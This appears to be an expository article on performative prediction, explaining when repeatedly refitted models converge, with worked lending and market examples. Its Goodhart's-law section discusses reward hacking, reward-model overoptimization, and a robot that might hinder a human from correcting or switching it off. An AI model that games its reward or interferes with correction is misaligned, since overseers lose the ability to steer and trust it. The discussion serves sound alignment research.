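# Convergence of repeatedly refitted models when the population responds to them

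## The refitting loop and the argument built on it

Many lenders fit a statistical model to the records of past borrowers, use it to score how likely each new applicant is to default, and decide from the score whether to lend. Once a lender starts using the score, the applicants change. Some learn that open credit lines count against them and close a few. Others get a poor score, pay a higher interest rate as a result, and default because of the higher rate. The lender's new records no longer resemble the ones it used to fit the model, so it fits the model again, and the applicants adjust again. Refitting (or retraining) means fitting a model again to data collected while the previous version was in use. The responder is whoever or whatever changes its behaviour because of the model.

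The loop is common. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the examples of a navigation service whose fastest route clogs once enough drivers follow it, and school districts that spend extra resources on pupils who a model predicts will drop out. Developers of language models run a version of the loop when they train a system against a learned score and then refit the score. In the bank's case, the survey treats applicants who rearrange their finances as a harder problem than the interest rate, because they break the correlations the model relies on. The bank could perhaps handle the interest rate by predicting default conditional on it.

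Two things are worth knowing about such a loop: whether it settles, and whether the place where it settles is any good.

### The notation, with a loan worked out in numbers

A record z = (x, y) consists of the applicant's features x and the outcome y, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The vector θ contains the model's parameters, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on that record. Under squared loss, a model that gave a defaulter a 0.7 probability of default incurs a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

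Textbook statistics looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss on one fixed distribution of records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map D(θ), the rule that gives, for each deployed model θ, the distribution of data that results. (The adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it does the promising.) The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that the model itself induces:

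$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The bank does not minimize this quantity when it refits. It takes the data that the last model induced, holds them still, and looks for the best fit. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealized procedure, in which each fit is exact, repeated risk minimization:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

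In the first formula, θ appears in both the loss and the distribution. In the second, the distribution is the one produced by the old model θₜ, so only the loss varies with θ. The map from models to distributions is fixed, so a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of what came before it.

The same paper illustrates the loop with a toy example about a biased coin, recast here as lending. Let x = 1 for applicants with some warning sign and x = −1 for those without it. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θx, so θ is the weight it puts on the sign. The actual probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where 0.2x is the effect of the sign itself and 0.2θx is the effect of the interest rate set from the score. A bank that starts by ignoring the sign (θ = 0) fits a weight of 0.2 to its data. After it deploys that model, interest rates change, and the next fit gives 0.2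 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. The two fits after that give 0.248 and 0.2496.

The sequence converges to 0.25, a fixed point that refitting leaves unchanged (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25). Such a model is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it induces. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk, and the two can differ. Here the optimum is θ = ⅓, where the expected loss is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point.

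Three quantities govern whether refitting settles, and the toy case gives a value for each.

The first, sensitivity, is defined using the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share of probability moved times the distance it travels. Raising θ by 0.1 turns 2 in 100 applicants with the warning sign from repayers into defaulters, and 2 in 100 of the rest from defaulters into repayers. This moves 2% of the probability a distance of 1, so the earth mover's distance is 0.02. The sensitivity ε is the largest earth mover's distance that the induced distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters, which here is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

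Strong convexity, γ, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward in θ. The squared loss in the example has γ = 2, so a weight 0.1 away from the best fit raises the expected loss by at least (2/2) × 0.1² = 0.01. Joint smoothness, β, is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the loss (its slope in θ) changes when θ or the data change. Switching one applicant from repayment to default changes the gradient by 2, and β is also 2.

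The contraction ratio ρ = εβ/γ is 0.2 in the example. The distance to the fixed point shrinks by the same ratio with each refit, from 0.25 to 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges whenever ρ is below 1.

### Where the theory comes from

Economists noticed this problem first. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the formal answer to work published in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon, who showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, some forecast will come true after publication. For example, if announcing a turnout of ŷ produces a turnout of 0.8 − 0.6ŷ, an announcement of 0.5 is correct.

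The loop entered machine learning through work on spam filtering. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who rewrites messages to get past it, and in 2012 Michael Brückner, Christian Kanzow and Tobias Scheffer analysed the equilibria of such prediction games. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues, gave the field its standard model, in which people change their features, at a cost, before being classified. In a paper that first appeared in 2020, Perdomo and colleagues replaced the particular cost function with just the bound ε on how far the data move. They studied what refitting does in the long run, which earlier work on drifting data had mostly not addressed.

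### Goodhart's law and the reply to it

The bank wants sound loans and guides its lending by a predicted default rate, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that goal. Goodhart's law is the informal claim that proxies become less reliable when used. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy in 1975 and later warned that a regularity found in past data is apt to break down when somebody relies on it "for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Hoskin in 1996, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training language models from human feedback. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against equating the law with performative prediction, since drivers who clog a recommended road are not manipulating anything.

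As *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, the law predicts that optimizing a proxy will improve the true objective until the correlation between the two breaks, after which further optimization will do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a recommender system whose designer cares about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are finite, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

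Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 units each and the other two quantities at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. It then raises revenue and engagement equally, which lowers the other two. The total rises until all four are at 5, where it peaks at 20. After that the total falls, but the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1.

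Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version for settings where pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. In such settings, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually lowers the designer's utility, provided that attribute can fall low enough. The end state is worse the further the attribute can fall.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take the same fear to its limit. They consider objectives that reward outcomes and ignore the means, and ask how much information about the designer's wishes such an objective must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. Their lower bound, in bits, is

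$$\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,v\big)$$

where p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome, V† is the lowest acceptable value, and v is roughly what the agent would deliver while maximizing an arbitrary goal. The second factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two coins with those biases are. With p at one in a million, V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the bound comes to about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, hardly out of reach.

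The alarming conclusion therefore depends on much more extreme inputs. Marklund and colleagues argue that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of outcomes because any given one is probably unattainable. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, and they relax this assumption only for clusters of outcomes with identical value.

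Both results concern a fixed proxy. Some fear that optimizing a proxy ends in catastrophe. The bank's practice suggests an optimistic answer, that if we keep correcting the proxy, the optimizer never optimizes a wrong one very far. This argument has four premises.

1. Each refit makes the proxy accurate where the optimizer now is.
2. The sequence of refits converges.
3. The point it reaches is good by the true goal.
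4. A capable optimizer responds in the way that the convergence theorems assume.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the proxy gap as an output's true reward minus its proxy reward, and locates the problem in regions unlike the data used to build the proxy. Fresh data from those regions ought to close the gap there, which supports premise 1. But some of the gap comes from selecting on noise, which happens even in familiar regions. If a proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, an item whose proxy score is 4 points above average has a true value only 2 points above average, on average. This effect is usually called regressional Goodhart, while breakdown far from the data is called extremal Goodhart.

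Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the decay of learned scores for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In a post of the same title, they predict that repeated refitting will reduce the extremal kind of decay and leave the regressional kind. They acknowledge that this prediction needs extra assumptions.

Premises 1 and 2 can hold while premise 3 fails. In the loan example, the bank ends with a model whose probabilities are all correct. Yet 75 per cent of the applicants with the warning sign now default, against 70 per cent when the bank ignored the sign, because the score raised their interest rates. The default rate of the other applicants falls by the same amount. The bank's data would not reveal this change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model induces never contradict it, even when another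 model would do better.

Capability bears most directly on premise 4, which can be doubted even when the responders are human. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica considers people who oversee a model's recommendations. A small update, even one that improves accuracy, may produce a few predictions so unexpected that the overseers stop trusting the model and decide everything themselves. A small change in the parameters would then cause a large change in the data, so ε could not be small.

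### The reply in print, and its denial

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell come closest to stating the reply in print. In the second half of their paper, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either switches the robot off or gives it a new proxy. Each new proxy names the attributes with the highest marginal value per unit of the limited resource. In the recommender example, these are always the scarcest attributes. The designer would begin with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes are equal, which is the optimum. In general, this procedure guarantees improvement at each step but does not guarantee reaching the best state. To guarantee that, they need a robot that also leaves every unnamed attribute unchanged.

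The guarantee depends on four strong conditions. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an attribute missing from the proxy only as far as doing so improves the proxy. Without this condition, the human can do no better than switch the robot off at once. The robot must also move slowly relative to the interval between corrections, and it must not hinder the human in changing the proxy. Finally, the human must know the marginal value of every attribute, including those left out of the proxy, which grants premise 1 outright. Greater capability would probably make the robot faster and more likely to interfere, so the theorem is weakest as an answer to the fear when applied to the highly capable robots that prompt it.

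Marklund and colleagues write more cautiously that an agent should do better if the designer updates the proxy as events unfold, and they leave to future work the conditions under which this averts catastrophe. They also caution that, although a designer can usually patch a reward function against any failure already identified, there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A refit corrects failures that have shown up in the data. The 2025 paper *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports that learned scores for language models grow more robust over successive refits, though a small amount of overoptimization remains after four.

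John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* disputes this view. Wentworth grants that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works in most technical fields, and that humanity probably survives if it works for AI. He concludes that the worlds in which AI kills people are, in general, worlds where that loop has broken down. This is a reasonable argument about where to direct research, but it doesn't estimate how likely the breakdown is. It also says little about intermediate cases, where correction fixes the faults people can see but leaves, or even conceals, the ones they can't.

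A later response, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers one of those cases, a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and accepts correction in situations resembling its training. Its author wonders whether careful iteration could make such a system accept correction everywhere, but still thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

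## When repeated refitting converges

The reply to Goodhart's law assumes that the refits converge. The main support for this assumption is a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues about repeated risk minimization, in which every refit is exact. The theorem is easiest to follow with a single parameter.

### A forecast that changes the crowd

Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a weekly market, in thousands above or below last year's average, and some people read the forecast before deciding whether to go. If the site publishes θ, attendance y is 1 + sθ on average. A positive slope s means that people like a crowd, and a negative slope means that they avoid one. The site's loss is (y − θ)²/2. The best fit under this loss is the average of the data, so each refit gives

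$$\theta_{t+1}=1+s\,\theta_t$$

Starting from a forecast of 0, four different slopes lead to these sequences:

| Slope s | Successive forecasts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | settles at ⅔ |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | runs away |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | swings ever wider |

Refitting leaves a forecast unchanged if θ = 1 + sθ, which gives θ = 1/(1 − s). Each refit multiplies the distance to that point by |s|. When s = 1.2, the point is −5, and a forecast of −5 would come true. But a site that publishes −4.9 will next publish −4.88 and then −4.856, moving further from −5 each time. Refitting can therefore move a model away from a nearby performatively stable one. When s = 1, there is no stable forecast, and the site raises its figure by 1 every week. When s = −1, a site that starts at 0 alternates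 between 0 and 1.

If the forecast affects only the average attendance and not the spread, raising the forecast by one unit moves attendance by |s|, so the theorem's sensitivity ε is |s|. The gradient of the loss is θ − y, which changes by one unit when either θ or y does, so the strong convexity γ and the joint smoothness β are both 1. The contraction ratio ρ = εβ/γ is therefore |s|.

### The theorem and its proof

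Write G(θ) for the model that the learner gets by refitting to the data that θ induces. The theorem assumes a loss with strong convexity γ and joint smoothness β, and a distribution map with sensitivity ε. Then any two deployed models θ and θ′ satisfy

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model θ_PS, and repeated risk minimization approaches it from any starting point:

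$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\|\;\le\;\rho^{\,t}\,\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|$$

The proof bounds the distance between two refits, u = G(θ) and v = G(θ′). In the market with s = 0.5, for example, forecasts of 0 and 1 lead to refits of u = 1 and v = 1.5.

Strong convexity gives a lower bound on a certain slope. Since u is the best fit to the first dataset, the expected loss on that dataset does not fall in any direction from u. Its curvature is at least γ, so on the way from u to v the slope must build up by at least γ per unit of distance. If g(v) is the gradient at v on the first dataset, then

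$$g(v)\cdot(v-u)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\|v-u\|^2$$

In the market, the slope at 1.5 is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and both sides equal 0.25.

The model v is the best fit to the second dataset. On that dataset, moving from v back towards u cannot reduce the loss, so the gradient g′(v) satisfies g′(v)·(v − u) ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the previous line gives

$$\big(g(v)-g'(v)\big)\cdot(v-u)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\|v-u\|^2$$

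Both gradients belong to the same model v, so they can differ only because the data differ. Sensitivity and smoothness limit that difference. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and moving a record by one unit changes its gradient by at most β. The average gradient can therefore change by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. (The formal name for this step is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.) It follows that

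$$\gamma\,\|v-u\|^2\;\le\;\varepsilon\beta\,\|\theta-\theta'\|\,\|v-u\|$$

and dividing by γ‖v − u‖ gives the first claim. The market meets every one of these bounds exactly.

The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink all distances by some ratio ρ below 1. Under such a map, each step of the sequence is at most ρ times as long as the previous one. The steps therefore have a finite total length, so the sequence converges, and its limit is a fixed point. There cannot be two fixed points, because refitting would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

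Mathematicians call this a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. The speed depends on ρ. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold takes at most 10 refits when ρ is 0.5, 66 when it is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99. A lender that refits once a quarter could need up to sixteen and a half years when ρ is 0.9.

Rescaling the parameters does not help refitting converge. If the learner replaces each parameter with a new one twice as large, the data move half as far per unit of parameter change, so ε halves. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, point out that the rescaling also divides the strong convexity by 4 and the smoothness in the data by only 2, so ρ does not change.

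### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Their simplest counterexample drops only strong convexity. The loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but has no curvature.

Suppose β = 1, ε = 0.01 and the starting model is θ = 0.1. The outcome is 0.001, so a new model φ has a loss of 0.001φ. This loss is almost flat, but it is still lowest at the endpoint φ = −1. The next outcome is −0.01, which reverses the slope and makes +1 the best fit. The models then alternate between −1 and +1 forever, however small ε is. The only stable model is 0, and refitting reaches it only by starting there.

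Strong convexity here limits how far the best fit can move when the data change slightly, whereas in ordinary statistics it only speeds up the search for that fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the failure by saying that each refit has to improve the model by more than the resulting shift damages it. A learner can supply the missing curvature by adding a penalty (γ/2)φ² to the loss. The refit is then −(εβ/γ)θ, as long as this lies within the allowed range, and repeated refitting converges to 0 when εβ is less than γ, though this doesn't guarantee that the penalized model is any good.

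A second counterexample keeps strong convexity and drops smoothness. The outcome is again y = εθ, and the loss is

$$C\max(-1,\,y\theta)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\theta-1)^2$$

The first term has a kink where yθ = −1, and the constant C is large enough for this term to dominate. With ε = 0.1, the model θ = 2 induces an outcome of 0.2. The first term is then at its lowest for any θ of −5 or less, and the best fit is −5 because the second term favors the value closest to 1. That model induces an outcome of −0.5, for which the best fit is 2 again. At the kink, a small change in the data causes a large change in the gradient, which violates the smoothness condition.

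In the third counterexample, the market with a slope of at least 1, the loss has both properties but ρ is at least 1.

These examples are why Perdomo and colleagues call their conditions necessary as well as sufficient. "Necessary" here means that no weaker list of conditions of this kind guarantees convergence for every problem that meets it. A particular loop can still converge when ρ is far above 1. Suppose the market forecast changes only how unpredictable attendance is, so that y is 1 + 5θ or 1 − 5θ with equal probability. Then ε = 5 and ρ = 5, but the average of y is always 1, so the first refit gives 1 and later ones change nothing. This is possible because the sensitivity ε includes every change in the data, even changes that don't affect the fit.

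Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several other feedback loops to which the contraction argument applies. When several learners train a model together and each influences only part of the data, whether a stable model exists depends on their average sensitivity. A generative model retrained partly on its own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

### Smaller steps and limited data

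Exact refitting is an idealization. Developers of large models often adjust the existing parameters a little, deploy the result and adjust again. Repeated gradient descent is the version of this in which the learner takes one step of size η down the slope of the loss on the current data:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Perdomo and colleagues' proof that this converges covers only ε below γ/(β + γ), even when the steps are very small. For the market, that means a slope between −½ and ½. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that, with a suitable step size, gradient descent converges whenever ρ is below 1, provided the stable point is not on the edge of the permitted range. Once ρ is 1 or more, for some problems no choice of step sizes makes it converge. Gradient descent is slower than exact refitting, though. At s = 0.5 their formula gives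 a step size of 0.2, and the first three forecasts are 0, 0.2 and 0.38. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 2, compared with half for an exact refit.

The direction of the step gives the simplest explanation of why this works. The ideal gradient is the one on the data at the stable point, but the learner has only the gradient on today's data. The error is at most εβ times the distance to the stable point, while the ideal gradient is at least γ times that distance, so the relative error is at most ρ. The step therefore points at most 30 degrees away from the right direction when ρ is 0.5, at most 64 degrees away when ρ is 0.9, and less than 90 degrees away for any ρ below 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take this explanation from Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao, who used it to carry over guarantees for a range of standard training methods.

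Small steps can also make some loops converge when exact refitting does not. At s = −1.2, a step size of 0.5 keeps the overshooting small and produces forecasts of 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, close to the stable value of 0.4545. At s = 1.2, steps of any size move the forecast further from the stable value, because each change in the forecast moves the outcome even further in the same direction.

So far we have assumed that the learner knows each induced distribution exactly, but a real lender has a finite number of records. Perdomo and colleagues show that if ρ is below ½ and the samples are large enough, refitting to samples brings the model within δ of the stable point and keeps it there, with high probability. The required sample size grows like (1/εδ)^m, where m is the number of entries in a record. With ten features, one outcome and εδ = 0.1, that means a hundred billion records per round,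 ignoring constant factors. The number is so large because a sample in many dimensions is far from its source distribution in earth mover's distance unless the sample is very large.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this by analysing stochastic gradient descent, in which the learner updates the model after each record. In their greedy deployment, the learner also releases the model after each update. The model's expected squared distance from the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k records, the same rate as in ordinary training on fixed data. The constant grows as ρ approaches 1. With β = γ = 1 and everything else equal, guaranteeing the same accuracy under the bound takes about 25 times as many records at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0.5.

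The running example is a travel-time service. Suppose a trip usually takes 30 minutes, and rain would add 12 if nobody looked at the forecast. A forecast of 12 extra minutes keeps enough drivers off the road that the rain adds only 6. A forecast of 6 brings some of them back, and the delay becomes 9. With further refits, the forecast settles at 8. A greedy service would adjust its model after every trip.

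However, releasing a model is often expensive, so under lazy deployment the learner makes many updates between releases. To reach a squared error of 0.0001, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 releases and 10,000 records, while one lazy schedule needs about 100 releases but around a million records. In experiments, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that greedy deployment generally does better when people respond weakly, and lazy deployment when they respond strongly. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that a learner who knows the response well enough to simulate it can avoid the choice by running all the rounds on a computer before releasing anything.

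### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset on Kaggle, choosing them so that 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. They rescaled each of the ten features to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The lender fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default.

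Applicants can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans they have. Each applicant wants a low score but pays a cost for changing x to x′, and so maximizes

$$-\theta\cdot x'-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\|x'-x\|^2$$

The gain per unit of change is −θ, and the marginal cost is (x′ − x)/ε. Setting the two equal gives the best response x′ = x − εθ on the features open to change. A larger ε makes manipulation easier, and ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. At ε = 80, a weight of only 0.01 on open credit lines makes every applicant lower that feature by 0.8 standard deviations, without changing whether they default.

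The logistic loss is not strongly convex, so Perdomo and colleagues added a penalty on large weights with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. With ten standardized features, β is at least about 2.5, so the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.02. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 meets this condition. Refitting settled within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. In a version with two features, both open to manipulation, a large ε made the weights oscillate.

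Gradient steps also converged for small ε, although none of the values met the condition under which Perdomo and colleagues had proved convergence. The bounds are therefore conservative, at least here. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether refitting would converge in real lending, because its applicants know the weights exactly, respond at once and follow a formula chosen to have a known sensitivity. The lender also picked γ. A heavier penalty would have extended the range of ε that the theorem covers, but the model would have made less use of the data.

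### Measuring sensitivity in predictions

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by working with a network's predictions instead of its parameters. The squared error (ŷ − y)²/2 is strongly convex in the prediction ŷ, however complicated the network that produced it. Predictions are also closer to what people respond to, since an applicant would get the same treatment from two networks with different weights but identical outputs.

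They measure the distance between two models as the root of the average squared difference between their predictions, taken over the population as it was before any model was deployed. For the data they replace earth mover's distance with the χ² divergence, which for densities p and p′ is

$$\chi^2(p',p)=\int\frac{(p'(z)-p(z))^2}{p(z)}\,dz$$

If a group grows from 10% to 12% of applicants, the divergence is 0.02²/0.10 + 0.02²/0.90, or about 0.0044. The new sensitivity ε is the largest divergence per unit of squared distance between predictions. Two further constants enter. M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and C limits how much rarer any kind of applicant can become. If the set of available models is convex, meaning that it includes every average of two of its members, refitting converges when

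$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}<1$$

Networks of a fixed size do not form such a set, because representing the average of two networks generally requires a larger one. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for these networks under squared error. If twice the ratio is below 1, the models approach a neighbourhood of the stable predictor, and the neighbourhood shrinks as the networks get better at approximating the true averages. Mofakhami and colleagues added this result after publication, and the conference paper now carries an erratum.

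The χ² divergence is a demanding measure. It becomes infinite as soon as one model induces a kind of record that never occurs under another. The applicants simulated by Perdomo and colleagues would break the condition, since any change in the weights moves each of them to a new point. A milder measure will not do, though. Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case with small sensitivity in earth mover's distance where the model's slope, in suitable units, follows the rule

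$$a_{t+1}=\frac{3.75}{a_t}$$

Refitting changes the slope from 1.5 to 2.5 and then back to 1.5. The data move only slightly each time, but the prediction function is so steep that its values at the old and new positions are far apart.

Mofakhami and colleagues ran their experiment on the same Kaggle data, using a network with two layers and six hidden units. The lender rejects each applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where the predicted risk f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant gets new values for the changeable features, copied at random from somebody else. A larger δ weakens the feedback because the model has less influence over who gets rejected. For networks, the theorem guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood when δ is above about 0.67. They tried δ values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and report convergence at 0.7 and 0.9, including with larger networks of up to 32 hidden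 units. The theorem does not cover 0.1 or 0.4.

It does extend the theorem, but the setting is undemanding. Within the range the guarantee covers, the lender rejects more than two-thirds of the applicants it considers perfectly safe. Applicants also draw new features at random rather than seeking ones the model favours, so the experiment provides little evidence about responders who optimize.

### Using data from earlier rounds

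In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) examine whether a better analysis or a better way of refitting could improve on ρ. They prove that ρᵗ is the best rate anyone can guarantee for repeated risk minimization under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues. The market shows why, since its error shrinks by exactly |s| with each refit. They also refine the prediction-based theorem by weighting differences in prediction by how common each kind of applicant is after deployment. This removes C from the ratio, and they show that the resulting rate is also the best possible.

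Permitting a higher ratio requires a different procedure. Repeated risk minimization uses only the latest round's data, so Khorsandi and colleagues instead fit each model to a mixture of data from several rounds. This leaves the stable points unchanged. In the prediction-based setting, with C close to 1, averaging the last two rounds raises the permitted ratio from 1 to about 1.155.

In the market, the two-round rule is

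$$\theta_{t+1}=1+s\,\frac{\theta_t+\theta_{t-1}}{2}$$

At s = −1.2, where ordinary refitting produces ever wider swings, the forecasts under this rule are 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66 and 0.51, and the swings die out. The forecasts converge for any slope between −2 and 1. At s = 1.2 they still diverge. At s = 0.5 they converge more slowly than under ordinary refitting, because including old data slows a forecast that was already moving in the right direction. Averaging therefore has much the same strengths and weaknesses as taking small steps.

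Under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, for some problems, refitting on data from past rounds cannot converge faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ, however the rounds are mixed. Old data can therefore at best halve the ratio ρ.

Khorsandi and colleagues tried several window lengths on the credit data, with the same random redrawing of features after a rejection. They tracked how much a model's loss changes when the population responds to its release. Using two rounds of data instead of one cut this change nearly in half in the early rounds, and some advantage remained after fifty rounds. Lengthening the window further brought smaller and smaller gains, while the time and memory for each refit grew in proportion to the window. This measure probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because mixing in old data makes successive models more alike, which reduces the change in loss even when the models are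 still some way from the stable point.

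## Stable, optimal and good fixed points

If repeated refitting converges, it ends at a performatively stable model. Calling this result good could just mean that the model fits the data it induces, which is true by definition. It could mean that no other model would have a lower loss once people had responded to it, which is performative optimality. Or it could mean that the outcomes are good by some goal the loss doesn't include, such as how many borrowers keep their homes. Premise 3 of the reply to Goodhart's law is about the true goal, but convergence guarantees only that the model fits the data it induces.

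### The loan example in full

The loan example, adapted from the biased coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, can be worked out by hand. The bank predicts a default probability of ½ + θx, where x is 1 for applicants with the warning sign and −1 for the rest. If the bank deploys a model with weight φ, the actual default probability is ½ + (μ + εφ)x, with μ = ε = 0.2.

When the true probability is p and the prediction is q, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first part is randomness that no prediction can remove, and the second is the error in the prediction. Since x² = 1, a model θ has the following expected loss on the data induced by φ:

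$$\tfrac14-(\mu+\varepsilon\varphi)^2+(\mu+\varepsilon\varphi-\theta)^2$$

A refit holds φ fixed, so it can reduce only the last term, which it does by choosing θ = μ + εφ. A stable model has θ = φ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

To find the optimal model, set φ = θ before minimizing:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

The slope of this curve is zero at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = ⅓.

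The optimal model gets the probabilities wrong. It predicts that 83.3% of applicants with the warning sign will default, but only 76.7% do. This error adds 0.0044 to the loss. But the exaggerated score raises interest rates for these applicants and lowers them for everyone else, which makes the outcomes in both groups less random. The irreducible part of the loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1789, which more than offsets the error.

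There are two ways to lower performative risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. When the bank goes from 0.25 to ⅓, its loss on the current data rises by 0.0069, but the applicants' response then lowers the loss by 0.0111. A refit minimizes loss only on the current data, so it never makes this move.

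### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies close to every optimal one if people respond weakly enough:

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\|\;\le\;\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

Here L_z is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. To see why the bound holds, let d be the distance between the two models. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss on those data at least γd²/2 higher. But the optimal model has the lower performative risk, so its loss must fall by at least γd²/2 when the data move from the stable model's distribution to the optimal model's. That movement can change its loss by at most L_zεd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

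In the loan example, weights between 0 and ½ keep the predictions between 0 and 1. Changing one outcome then changes the loss by at most 1, so L_z = 1, and with γ = 2 the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083. The bound places the optimal weight between 0.05 and 0.45, a range too wide to be much help to the bank.

A corollary limits the difference in performative risk to 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ is the most the loss can change per unit of θ. For the bank, this limit is 0.44. Performative risk varies by less than 0.07 over the whole range of weights, so the corollary rules out nothing here.

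Both results are informative when people respond weakly and the loss has strong curvature and changes little when the data change slightly. They also help with losses that are convex but have no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues show that adding a suitable penalty to such a loss makes refitting converge to a model whose risk exceeds the minimum by an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε). Because of the square root, the response must be about a quarter as strong to halve this excess.

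### When refitting finds the worst model

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs an example to show how bad a stable model can be. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ² and the data are z = εθ. The bound is not useful in this case.

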